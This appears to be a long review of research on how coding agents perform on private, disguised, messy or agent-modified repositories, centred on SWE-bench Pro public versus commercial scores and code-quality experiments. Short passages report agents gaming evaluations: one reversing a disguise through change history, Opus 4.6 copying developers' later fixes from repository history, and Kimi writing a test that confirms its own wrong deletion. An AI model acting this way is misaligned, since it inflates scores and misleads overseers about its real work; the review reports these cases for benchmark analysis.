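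Misleading names seem to be worse than meaningless ones, at least for small and older models. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the original names with similar ones, placeholders such as `func0`, or names from unrelated code. Performance generally fell as the names became less informative or more misleading. When the names came from unrelated code, the models often described what the names suggested instead of what the code did. Newer models can make related mistakes. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed disguised code.

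Changing names affected people less than models in the one direct comparison. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) used results from 50 computer science students who had predicted the output of functions shorter than 15 lines. The students were right 40.5% of the time with the original names, 38.7% with uninformative names and 38.0% with misleading ones. The two best of the small models tested were also little affected by uninformative names, but misleading ones lowered their scores by 11 and 12 points. Such short functions probably understate the importance of names, because anyone can read 15 lines in full. In a repository with hundreds of thousands of lines, people and agents use names to decide what to read.

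There is also direct evidence that names help models retrieve memorised answers. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) changed the inputs of published programs so that the correct outputs changed too, then counted how often a model still gave the old output. On one set of programming-contest problems, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times when strings of similar-looking characters replaced them and twice when misleading names did. Poor readability is a less natural explanation for this drop in memorised answers, though it could explain additional mistakes.

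Both explanations are therefore probably partly right. The SchrodingerRepo control favours familiarity as the main cause, but only for one model, and a larger set of new tasks would give stronger evidence. A better disguise would use names that describe the code as well as the originals do. Researchers could check this by timing programmers who know neither version.

Some disguises add difficulty of their own. In *RepoMirage*, Li and colleagues routed imports through chains of extra files, placed altered copies of the relevant file near the real one, and moved constants out of the code into separate data files. The average resolve rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the agents opened nearly three times as many files. A newcomer to the project would have to untangle the same chains and decoys, so the drop does not measure familiarity, and the study is closer to an experiment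 on badly structured code.

### Stronger agents and partial disguises

In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and three others. They applied random combinations of 14 changes, such as swapping the branches of a condition or inserting code that never runs, to 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The only existing names they changed were those of local variables, which exist only inside one function. Each agent attempted every original task 20 times and each of its 20 altered versions once, which measures random variation much better than a single run does.

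The drops were small. The largest was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, and only 6 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark had a statistically significant drop. This fits the mild effects of reordering and rewriting in SchrodingerRepo. But the average drop was larger on Pro than on Verified for both harnesses, although OpenAI found much less recall on Pro. If memory of the benchmark were the main cause, a larger drop on Verified would be more likely. This comparison depends on few tasks, though, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the 6.7-point drop.

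A disguise can also fail. In one of Mahmud and colleagues' runs, MiniMax M2.5 checked the change history, found that the latest change had altered the code, and reversed it before submitting its fix. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026), a study of recovering original names from disguised code, warns that a model may also recognise the code around a replaced name and recall the original. A small drop in performance therefore doesn't prove that the agent can work without familiar cues, because the disguise may have failed.

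A narrower experiment disguised only file paths, but it included a recent model. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) replaced the paths in 193 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench, with meaningless labels. They left the code unchanged and asked agents to find a file that needed fixing. GPT-4.1-mini found a correct file in 142 tasks with the original paths and 92 with the disguised ones. The newer gpt-6.1-sol found one in 188 tasks under both conditions.

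The harness made an even larger difference. With GPT-4o, the Agentless system fell from 135 successes to zero because it chooses files from the directory tree before reading any code. Moatless, which relies more on searching the code, fell only from 143 to 131 with the same model. An agent that picks files by their names could fail on a private repository with uninformative paths even if its model can understand the code.

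Real renames seem to do less harm than artificial ones. Chen, Lao and colleagues also tested a model that uses files' paths and opening lines to rank them by how likely they are to need a fix. Replacing every path with a meaningless code lowered its accuracy by 16 points, and using readable names from unrelated projects lowered it by 21, though the gap between the two could be due to chance. In a separate set of 862 issues whose target file had once been renamed, showing that file under its oldest name lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points. That test changed only one path, so the disguise was milder as well as more realistic.

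The result for gpt-6.1-sol suggests that a strong agent can navigate a repository without informative paths. It doesn't show how well the agent would perform under SchrodingerRepo's full disguise, because the code still contained the projects' own class and function names, and a model could recognise the projects from those names.

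## Scores on recent, held-out and private code

Django is a public project, so a model may recognize it however well researchers disguise it. Benchmark makers have also tried to test agents on tasks or code that the models cannot have seen in training, using recent issues, secret tasks and private repositories.

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Live keep adding recently resolved issues from public repositories. A model can't have memorised the fix for an issue newer than its training data, but that data may still include the project's older code. Scores on old and new issues are hard to compare directly because the new ones may be harder.

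SWE-bench-secret consists of 457 unpublished tasks from popular projects. Keeping the tasks secret prevents companies from training on them or tuning their agents to them. But the fixes are in the projects' public histories, so a model may have seen them in training. A secret task rules out a memorised answer only if the fix is newer than the model's training data. Even then, the training data may include earlier code from the same project.

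Private code removes both advantages, as long as nobody has leaked it. An agent still benefits from knowing the public languages and libraries the code uses, but so would a newly hired programmer. Private repositories usually differ from public ones in other ways too, which makes the public and private scores of SWE-bench Pro hard to compare.

### The three parts of SWE-bench Pro

Deng and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, divided the benchmark's 1,865 tasks as follows:

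| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Code | What Scale publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | open source | tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | open source | nothing so far |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | private, from early-stage startups | scores only |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms. Scale bought the startups' repositories.

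Scale is keeping the held-out part to check later whether models have overfit to the public tasks. Scores on it would also help to interpret the commercial results. The held-out tasks resemble the public ones but are secret, so lower scores on them would suggest that publishing the tasks had raised the public scores. A further drop on the commercial part would have to come from something else, such as unfamiliar code or harder work.

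To make a task, Scale took a change from a project's history and hired engineers to build an environment where the software and its tests would run. People then rewrote the description and added a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the hidden tests call. These additions can be very detailed. One public task asks for Google Books as a fallback source of information for Open Library, a site that aims to have a web page for every book. The requirements mention five of the project's files by path. They also name a new function, `stage_from_google_books`, and the file it belongs in, and specify that the code must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one result.

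Such detail prevents many unfair failures. But the agent also learns from it where to work, which is much of what familiarity with a project provides. If the commercial tasks have equally detailed requirements, their scores probably overstate how well agents would do in a private repository when given only a short request. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may be too prescriptive.

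### Whether chance could explain the first results

In September 2025, Deng and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones, a drop of 4.9 percentage points. GPT-5 resolved 23.1% and 14.9%, a drop of 8.2 points.

Each set is only a sample of possible tasks, so a model's scores would differ somewhat by chance even if the two sets were equally hard on average. For a resolve rate *p* measured on *n* tasks, the standard error, or typical size of this random variation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Opus 4.1, that is 1.5 points on the public set and 2.3 on the smaller commercial set. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, 5.4 points. Opus 4.1's drop of 4.9 points is within that margin, so it could be due to chance.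 GPT-5's drop of 8.2 points exceeds its margin of 5.2, so it is larger than chance would normally produce.

This calculation is too generous because it treats the tasks as independent. The public tasks come from only 11 repositories, and Deng and colleagues found that no model exceeded 10% on some repositories, while certain models exceeded 50% on others. A few unusually easy or hard repositories could therefore shift the average for a whole set.

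If the true resolve rates of individual repositories had a standard deviation of nine points, which is modest given that range, the margin of error for GPT-5's drop would grow to about 8.5 points and the drop would no longer be statistically significant. The wider margin is the right one for conclusions about private code in general, because the narrower one only shows whether these 18 startups' tasks were harder for GPT-5 than the tasks from these 11 public projects.

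All five models that Scale tested on both sets did worse on the commercial tasks. This is weaker confirmation than five independent tests would give, because the models all worked on the same two sets. If the commercial set happened to contain hard repositories, every score on it would have been lower.

### Different limits in the same paper

A later version of the paper shows a much larger apparent drop for GPT-5, mostly because of the limits that Scale placed on the runs. At its high reasoning setting, the model scores 41.8% on the public tasks and 15.7% on the commercial ones.

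In a note with the benchmark's code, Deng and colleagues explain that the original paper's runs stopped after 50 turns (actions by the agent) or $2 of computing cost per task. Because this held the models back, Scale repeated the public tests with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. Several scores from these longer runs, listed on the benchmark's project page, match those in the later paper's public table. The commercial table still has the original scores for Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and others. The general description of the method gives a limit of 50 turns for all models, so a reader could easily miss that the two tables seem to use different limits.

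The later paper also reports public results under the tighter limits, which allow a fairer comparison:

| GPT-5 setting | Limits | Public | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reasoning | 50 turns, $2 | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| High reasoning | 250 turns, no cost limit | 41.8% | – |

With the same limits, the drop is 10.2 points. The other 16 points come from giving the agent more time on the public tasks. The prompts seem to be the same kind, although the paper describes the commercial set's prompts in less detail.

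Claude Sonnet 4's public score rose even more, from 17.6% in the first version of the paper to 42.7% in the later one. That 25-point change, with the same model and tasks, is about three times the 8.5-point drop between public and commercial code that was originally reported for Sonnet 4. In an early breakdown of failed runs, Sonnet 4 had stopped without submitting a patch in 58% of cases and GPT-5 in 63%. These percentages are rough, because the breakdown includes more failures than are possible given the public scores, but they are consistent with the explanation that many runs ended too soon.

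The limits also affect claims about progress. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% matches GPT-5's score under the tight limits, so part of the rise comes from longer runs rather than better models.

Even equal limits may not be entirely fair. In the SchrodingerRepo experiment, unfamiliar names made agents search and read much more before they found the right code. A limit of 50 turns would therefore cause more failures in a private repository than in one the agent knows. With a generous budget, the drop may be smaller than 10.2 points.

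### Newer models on the commercial tasks

In September 2026, Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, copied newer commercial scores from the leaderboard of Scale, Deng and colleagues' company. Morph's public scores match Scale's public leaderboard. The commercial scores are less certain because they come only from Morph's copy. Scale Labs, Scale's leaderboard site, listed no commercial board on its overview page in October 2026.

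Scale used two harnesses, SWE-agent and the newer mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop in points | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | newer for both |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | newer for both |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | newer for both |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | newer for both |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% | 32.2% | 13.9 | newer for public only |
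| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 23.4% | 22.5 | older for both |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.3% | 18.0% | 25.3 | older for both |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 41.0% | 27.7% | 13.3 | older for both |

The drop for Claude Opus 4.5 is probably not a good measure of the difficulty of private code. Its successor, Opus 4.6, scored nearly 24 points higher on the commercial tasks but only 6 points higher on the public ones, and Anthropic's own scores for the two models on SWE-bench Verified are almost identical (80.9% and 80.8%). It seems more likely that Scale ran the older model's commercial test under worse conditions, perhaps with the original limits, than that the new model improved so much more on private code. Morph does not give the limits for the commercial runs.

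The harness can easily change a score by this much. According to Morph, GPT-5.2 Codex scores 56.4% on the public tasks in its developer's own harness and 41.0% in Scale's. That 15.4-point gap is larger than most drops from public to commercial code among models tested with the newer harness on both.

Those four models give the best comparison, and their scores drop by 10.2 points on average. The margin of error is six or seven points if tasks are treated as independent. The drops for Muse Spark, Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.4 are larger than that, but the drop for Opus 4.6 is not. Allowing for variation between repositories would widen the margins to nearly 10 points, about the size of the drops for the two Muse models.

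GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 points lower on the commercial tasks than on the public ones, while Opus 4.6 scored 4.8 points lower. If the commercial tasks were just harder, two models of similar ability should lose about the same amount. The gap between the two drops is slightly larger than chance would normally produce if the tasks were independent. GPT-5.4 may have benefited more from prior exposure to the public projects, but its harness settings may also have suited the public tasks better. Morph advises companies to choose a model for private code by its commercial score. That is reasonable when the differences are large, but the 3.7-point difference between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the commercial tasks is too small to rank them.

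Running the tests may also expose the private code, because an agent that uses a company's online model sends that company the code it reads. Scale Labs has a rule to feature a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. But the commercial leaderboard includes Anthropic models from several generations, so Scale either doesn't apply the rule to this benchmark or interprets it loosely.

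### Other differences between the public and commercial tasks

A fair comparison would account for programming language and task size. Deng and colleagues published their detailed analysis only for the public set, to avoid leaking the commercial code, so readers lack the information needed to explain the scores.

The mix of programming languages could affect scores a great deal. On the public tasks, some models resolved more than 30% of those in Python and Go, while results in JavaScript and TypeScript ranged from almost zero to over 30%. A hypothetical model that resolves 30% of Python and Go tasks and 15% of JavaScript and TypeScript tasks would score 22.5% on a set divided equally between the two pairs. If four-fifths of the startups' tasks were in JavaScript and TypeScript, it would score 18% on them. This difference is almost exactly the drop Scale first reported for Opus 4.1, and it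 would appear even if privacy had no effect. The real mix of languages in the commercial set may be quite different.

Task size is a similar problem because resolve rates fall as the reference patch grows and touches more files. Across SWE-bench Pro, the average patch changes 107 lines in 4.1 files, but the average for the commercial tasks alone may differ.

Faulty tests could also cause a drop. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, and its audit did not cover the commercial ones. If the commercial tests wrongly rejected an additional one in six of Muse Spark 1.1's correct patches, that alone would explain its 10-point drop.

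Some scores may also be inflated because the environments for the public tasks contained each project's complete change history, including the developers' later fix, which an agent could find and copy. A user who reported this to the makers of mini-SWE-agent in March 2026 found that Opus 4.6 had done so in 21 of 100 tasks, according to Morph. The older SWE-agent harness hid the folder that holds the history.

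Scale has not said whether its leaderboard runs used a corrected harness. If only the public environments contained the repository history, some models' public scores are too high, and so are their drops in score from public to commercial code. If the commercial environments contained it too, both scores may be too high. A model that has never seen a private repository can still find the answer in the repository's history unless the testers remove it.

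Under similar conditions, agents scored around 10 points lower on these startups' tasks than on the public ones. The evidence does not show how much of that gap is due to unfamiliar code. Muse Spark 1.1 still resolved about half of the private tasks, which suggests that the good results on public projects do not come mainly from memorized code.

### The revised public set

Morph describes a second version of the public set, which Scale released in September 2026. It has 642 tasks from 11 repositories, and every reference patch passes its tests. Agents work offline, and grading takes place in a separate, clean environment, which makes it harder to pass by looking up the answer or tampering with the tests.

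The best agents resolve almost all tasks in this version. Scale Labs reports 99.4% for Claude Opus 5, 99.2% for Gemini 4 Argon and 99.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. On a subset of 51 especially hard tasks, Opus 5 scores 98% and the other two about 92%.

Better tests probably explain part of the improvement over the scores on the original set, and the models are newer. The models may also have memorized some solutions in training, which they could use even when working offline. The original tasks had been public for a year, and the *AgentSeal* audit found copies of the reference patch in other repositories for almost a third of them.

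The 99% score on the revised public tasks isn't directly comparable with the 51.5% that leads the commercial leaderboard. The scores belong to different models, and faulty public tasks have since been removed or repaired. Morph's copy of the commercial leaderboard has no entry for Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon or Fable 5.1. These newer models may do much better on the commercial tasks than the older models did, but a public score this close to 100% can't be used to estimate how much better.

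Agents that fix issues almost perfectly may still be worse at other kinds of maintenance. Scale Labs also tests whether agents can restructure code without changing its behaviour, and the leading agent, GPT-6 Astra, scores 59%. On writing tests good enough for production use, Fable 5.1 leads with 67%. These benchmarks have their own tasks and standards, so the percentages are not directly comparable with resolve rates, but agents still have plenty of room to improve at work that helps keep code maintainable.

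### Startup code and old company code

SWE-bench Pro's commercial tasks come from early-stage startups, so most of the code is probably only a few years old. Software that a company has maintained for twenty years may have outdated components, several generations of design, and features that no current employee understands. Startup code can be messy too, especially if a small team wrote it in a hurry, but it has had less time to accumulate these problems.

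Scale's task selection also excludes much of the worst code. Scale kept only tasks with software that engineers could build and run, at least one fail-to-pass test, and other tests that give the same result every time. A repository with no useful tests could not contribute any tasks, although an agent would have the most trouble checking its own work there.

Programmers working in neglected code may spend most of their time finding out what the software is supposed to do, because the documentation is missing or wrong and the original developers have left. The detailed descriptions remove much of this work, since Scale's writers had already turned the hidden tests and the original change into explicit requirements.

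The benchmark also has little Java, C++ or Rust, as Deng and colleagues note. This limits it because many long-lived company systems use Java or C++. In Ahmed and colleagues' earlier study at Microsoft, C++ was the language in which models did clearly worse on private code.

Startups that agree to sell their code may not be typical of startups either. The private set also has only 276 tasks from 18 repositories, an average of about 15 per repository, compared with 66 in the public set. Taking fewer tasks from each repository helps cover a variety of companies, but 15 is too few to show reliably which kinds of private repository are hardest for models.

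PACE-Bench comes closer to established company code. It has 43 tasks in mature repositories at Alibaba and 750 audited grading criteria, or about 17 per task. Unlike a pass-or-fail resolve rate, these criteria can give credit for a partly successful change, but they do not make up for the small number of tasks, because an agent that misunderstands a task will probably miss many of its criteria at once. If an agent fully completed half of the tasks, the margin of error would be about ±15 points, which is larger than the average drop from the public to the commercial part of SWE-bench Pro.

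## Experiments on whether messy code makes models fail

In experiments that compared good and bad code directly, medium-sized models failed more often on messier code. Stronger agents mostly succeeded anyway, though they often did more work. SWE-bench Pro can't isolate the effect of bad code on agents because its startup repositories differ from its public ones in too many other ways.

### The CodeHealth score

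Two of the largest experiments measure quality with CodeHealth, a score from code-analysis software sold by the company CodeScene. The software looks for "code smells", patterns that tend to make code hard to understand or change. These include deeply nested conditions, duplicated code, functions with too many parameters and functions of 70 lines or more. The software combines the number and severity of the smells into a score from 1 to 10 for each file, and a file that scores at least 9 counts as healthy. The score is based on the structure of the code, so it doesn't measure whether the documentation is accurate or the tests are thorough.

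CodeScene has an interest in the results. Markus Borg, who worked on both experiments, is an employee, and Adam Tornhill, who worked on one, is its founder and chief technology officer, as Thoughtworks notes. They and their colleagues also produced much of the evidence that the score predicts defects and development time.

### Refactoring healthy and unhealthy files

Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, collected 5,000 Python programs that people had written for programming contests, half of them healthy and half unhealthy. Each program had 60 to 120 lines, at least one code smell and a set of tests that it passed. They removed the comments, asked models to refactor each program for maintainability, and counted a program as broken if any test then failed.

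| Model | Healthy files broken | Unhealthy files broken | Relative reduction on healthy files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 13.2% | 16.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19.3% | 27.8% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% | 24% |
| GLM-4-32B | 39.9% | 50.0% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% | 25% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% | 15% |

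The percentages in the last column can make small differences look large. Qwen would break about 28 of every 100 unhealthy files and about 19 of every 100 healthy ones, a reduction of roughly nine files, or 31%. Claude Code's 27% reduction amounts to only 1.4 files per hundred.

All five medium-sized models broke significantly fewer healthy files than unhealthy ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, broke 19 healthy files and 26 unhealthy ones, but the result is unclear because it ran on only 1,000 files. The 95% confidence interval runs from 59% fewer broken files on healthy code to 31% more. To reliably detect a difference of that size, 1.4 files per hundred, the researchers would have needed about 3,500 files of each kind. The experiment therefore doesn't show that code quality makes no difference to the agent.

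Claude Code also broke little because it often just renamed variables and tidied the formatting. It raised the score without breaking any tests in 25% of the unhealthy files, compared with 69% for the same model without the agent software.

The healthy and unhealthy files are different programs, so the comparison can't prove that the smells caused the failures. Contestants may have written messier code for harder problems, and models may break solutions to harder problems more often however clean the code is. Most of the unhealthy files are only mildly unhealthy, since just 10 of the 5,000 score below 6. Even for the medium-sized models, it was hard to predict which individual files would break. Simple rules did only slightly better than guessing when based on CodeHealth, file length and how predictable the code was to the model.

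### Telling an agent what to repair

*From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment that includes more low-quality code, using 24,620 contest programs in C++, Java and Python. An agent running Qwen3-Coder-30B refactored each program twice, once using only its own judgement and once with access to a CodeScene tool that lists a file's code smells and their locations. In the run with the tool, the agent edited and checked the code repeatedly. The researchers hid the tests from the agent in both runs to imitate a project with poor test coverage.

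The agent mostly renamed things when it had no guidance, but guidance led it to break long functions into smaller ones more often. Hagatulah and colleagues called a refactoring effective if the program still passed its tests and its CodeHealth score rose. Guidance raised the share of effective refactorings from 18% to 43% in C++, from 34% to 55% in Java and from 34% to 60% in Python. It also lowered the share of programs that passed their tests by 2 to 9 percentage points.

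Pass rates differ greatly between good and bad files, which these averages don't show. The table gives the pass rates that the researchers' statistical model predicts for files with initial scores of 5 and 9.

| Language | Unguided, score 5 | Unguided, score 9 | Guided, score 5 | Guided, score 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 61% | 62% | 34% | 71% |
| Java | 69% | 79% | 41% | 76% |
| Python | 68% | 82% | 28% | 79% |

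Code quality had no clear effect on the unguided agent in C++ and a moderate effect in Java and Python. When guidance pushed the agent to restructure the code, quality had a large effect in all three languages. A model can probably rename variables safely in a tangled function, but splitting the function up requires understanding how its parts depend on each other.

On badly degraded files, the additional failures outweighed the better structure. Guidance produced fewer effective refactorings below estimated scores of 4.9 for C++, 5.9 for Java and 7.1 for Python. These scores aren't safety thresholds, because guidance still increased test failures on files scoring up to 8.0 in C++ and about 9.6 in Java and Python.

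The estimates for bad code are based on few files. 479 C++ programs, 237 Java programs and 10 Python programs scored below 6, so the Python figures for a score of 5 are close to guesswork. The CodeScene tool also crashed in some runs, and those runs counted as failures. Crashes occurred in 13.1% of guided C++ runs on files scoring below 7 and 3.3% of those on files scoring above 7, so they account for part of the C++ drop. Java had too few crashes to explain its drop.

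The agent rarely compiled or ran its code before finishing, judging by the few session logs the researchers read. Compilation errors made up about a quarter of the guided failures in C++ and Java, and an agent that compiled its code could have caught them. A newer agent would probably compile its code, and its break-even scores could be much lower.

### The same repository in a clean and a messy version

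In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built clean and messy versions of six whole repositories and gave an agent the same tasks in both, a comparison that isn't possible with contest programs. They work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, a tool that checks code against a set of rules.

Three of the repositories were private SonarSource code in good condition. An AI agent made them messier by duplicating logic, merging small functions into large ones and adding code that never runs. It ran the tests after each round and rejected any changes that broke them. In one repository, the number of rule violations rose from 16 to 855. For three public repositories, an agent instead cleaned up existing problems.

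The 33 tasks described the desired behaviour without naming any files. In one, the agent had to record which stage of a job launch had failed, so that operators could see it on a dashboard. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted every task ten times in each version, 660 runs in all. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the clean versions and 92.1% in the messy ones. On the private repositories, which the model can't have memorised, it scored 3.3 points lower on the clean version of one and 1.3 and 1.5 points higher on the clean versions of the other two.

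The messy code did change how the agent worked. In the clean versions, it read 7% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. The saving came mainly from tasks involving several parts of a program. When the cleanup split one large function into many small ones, the agent sometimes had to read code in more places. Of the 27 tasks designed to show a difference, the agent used fewer input tokens on the clean code in 16 and more in the other 11.

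This is the best evidence that a capable agent can work in messy code, but the experiment may have missed some harm. Trivedi and Schmitt didn't check whether the agent broke the repositories' existing tests. They also discarded the 9.7% of runs that differed most from the typical run on the same task. If messy code occasionally makes an agent go badly wrong, that filter could have removed those runs.

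Both vendors use such results in their marketing. SonarSource's *A cleaner codebase results in less token usage* presents clean code as a way to control AI costs, and CodeScene's *Unhealthy code is burning your token usage* advertises that agents use "up to 50% more tokens" on unhealthy code. Because that figure is a maximum, it is a poor guide to the typical increase. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, clean code reduced input tokens by 47% on one task and increased them by 44% on another.

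### The cost of a 17,155-line file

A developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks found a much larger saving in a single program. *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026) describes an application that AI agents wrote almost entirely without human review. All the code for reading and writing stored data was in one highly repetitive file of 17,155 lines.

The developer had Claude refactor the file in steps. After each step, a fresh agent added the same small feature for marking items to watch, and the developer then discarded that change. Each agent had no memory of earlier attempts, so practice couldn't explain any improvement.

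The number of input tokens needed for the change fell by 83%, from about 159,600 to about 27,400. Removing repetition in the early steps saved almost nothing. Most of the saving came in the last step, when the largest remaining file shrank from 7,225 to 3,695 lines and the number of tokens fell by three-quarters. The total amount of code hardly changed, but the agent could now open the part it needed without reading the rest.

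At the prices of the time, the saving was worth about 40 cents per change. The refactoring used at most five million tokens, so if all tokens cost the same, it would pay for itself within 38 similar changes. The token counts are approximate, and the experiment covered only one change in one program. The developer measured cost but didn't report whether each version of the change worked. They also found that Claude was poor at choosing and carrying out refactorings without close direction, even though the project's normal workflow included a refactoring step.

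### Missing and misleading documentation

Deleting documentation only slightly lowers models' scores on questions about code, at least in projects that the models know. For *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) removed every comment and documentation file from ten of the SWE-bench projects and asked four models questions about the code. On 528 questions answerable from the code, the average score changed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 questions written from the documentation, it fell by 0.071. The models may have remembered some of the deleted text, so the loss could be larger in a private repository. The test also covers only understanding, and an agent that edits code might need the documentation more.

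Documentation helps most when it contains information missing from the code. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, wrote three small programs whose descriptions contained such information. In one, which controls access to a resource, the code applies the first rule that matches, but under the policy in its description, rules have priorities and a refusal wins a tie. A small model had to add a function that followed the intended policy. It failed all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it. The other two programs gave the same result. Descriptions that only restated readable code made no difference. They also didn't help agents resolve real issues in ten repositories when the agents could read the source.

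A neglected company system probably has many such unwritten rules. An agent can read every line of the access program and still not know that its owners consider the current behaviour wrong.

Wrong documentation can be worse than none. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents had to choose between a better and a worse way to write code. They chose the better way every time when a written standard agreed with the existing code, a third of the time without a standard, and never when the standard recommended the worse way.

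Mehtiyev and colleagues studied outdated instructions, which are less harmful because an agent can see the mistake in the repository. They used three real projects whose instruction files for agents still gave the old location of code or tests that had moved. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to fix 22 bugs with the outdated instruction, with a corrected one and with none, for a total of 732 runs. They fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions.

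The outdated instruction still caused trouble in one project, where it gave a test command that pointed to an empty location. The agents usually shortened the output with a second command, which reported success even though no tests had run. In 19 of 40 runs, Sonnet's first check of its repair ran no tests. It recovered each time but needed about two more actions per run than with the correct command. No agent corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would face the same problem.

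### Weak tests

Researchers have tested the effect of documentation more directly than the effect of weak test suites. A good experiment would give an agent the same task with thorough tests and with poor ones, then grade both results against a hidden, thorough set. The available studies instead show how much agents depend on the tests they run.

*TDAD* (2026) gave an agent a map of the tests that its changes could affect. The agent then broke 1.82% of regression tests, down from 6.08%. Part of the drop came from the agent submitting no patch more often, on 26% of tasks instead of 14%, and it resolved slightly fewer issues. A project with few tests would not get this protection, because the map would have few tests to list.

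Tests can also become outdated without failing. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) examines how agents update tests after the code changes. The agents run the tests, repair whatever fails and stop when everything passes. This works for broken tests, but it misses tests that still pass even though they no longer check the right behaviour. Neglected projects are likely to contain many of these outdated tests.

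Agents can write their own tests, but a test based on a misunderstanding will confirm it. *RepoClean* (2026), which asks agents to remove obsolete code from whole repositories, describes a run in which the model Kimi deleted an interface that the program still needed. Kimi then wrote a test to check that the interface was gone, and the test passed. One of the benchmark's own tests caught the error. In a project without that test, the deletion could have gone unnoticed until a user reported it. All seven models in the study made some previously passing test files fail.

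### Whether stronger agents erase the difference

Code quality may well matter less as agents improve. In Borg and colleagues' experiment, the medium-sized models broke 9 to 15 more files per hundred in unhealthy code than in healthy code, while Sonnet 4.5 broke 2.7 more and Claude Code 1.4 more. Sonnet 4.6 did equally well in SonarSource's clean and messy repositories. The models in both experiments are also well behind the best agents of late 2026, which may be able to handle worse code.

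The trend is less clear in relative terms. The strongest medium-sized model, Qwen, had the largest relative difference, and Claude Code's estimate is nearly as large, though very uncertain. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes in both good and bad code but still make proportionally more of them in bad code, which would make the practical problem smaller but not eliminate it.

The tasks may also have been too easy to reveal a difference. When an agent passes more than 90% of the tests in both versions of a repository, any effect of messy code is hard to detect. *RepoMirage*, the earlier experiment that added misleading copies and long import chains to public repositories, used harder tasks, and its changes lowered the average resolve rate by 17 points. Those changes were more adversarial than ordinary neglect, but they show that bad structure can make agents fail tasks they would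 otherwise complete.

None of this code closely resembles a neglected company system. A contest program is short, its purpose is clear, and no other file depends on it. SonarSource's private repositories are realistic in size, but an agent made them messy within a few rounds, and they kept their working builds and tests. The experiments also examine missing tests, wrong documentation and unexplained behaviour one at a time, if at all, while a neglected system may have all three. *Benchmarking Coding Agents on New vs Legacy Codebases* (Linkov, 2026) describes a more realistic case at the company Wisedocs, whose AI pipeline had become too complicated to update. Better agents saved work there but still didn't finish the job. One company's experience isn't enough to separate the effect of old code from that of a difficult project.

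## Experiments in which agents build on earlier agent changes

Technical debt shows only when somebody changes the code again, so some researchers keep an agent's changes and give it more tasks that build on them. If its success rate then falls, the cause could be the earlier changes or simply harder tasks. Two recent experiments separate these causes by running the same later task twice, once from human-written code and once from agent-written code.

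### Long sequences in public repositories

In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 100 pairs of versions from the histories of 68 Python projects. The two versions in each pair are on average 233 days and 71 commits (recorded changes) apart. The agents start from the older version and have up to 20 rounds to pass the newer version's tests. In each round, an "architect" agent examines the failing tests and describes up to five requirements in plain language, and a "programmer" agent implements them.

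The benchmark scores the code after every round. If the older version passes 100 tests and the newer one 120, an agent that reaches 110 has closed half the gap and scores 0.5. One that falls to 90 has lost a tenth of the original tests and scores −0.1. The main measure, EvoScore, is a weighted average of these scores, Σγⁱ*a*ᵢ / Σγⁱ, where *a*ᵢ is the score after round *i* and a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. The weighting is meant to reward early choices that make later progress easier. But an agent can also score well by solving most of the task at once, so EvoScore measures general skill as well as maintainability.

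The count of regressions is easier to interpret. Most of the 20 models completed fewer than 25% of the tasks without ever breaking a test that had passed before, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 50%. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. An agent with a 7% chance of breaking something in each round has only about a 23% chance of getting through 20 rounds without breaking anything.

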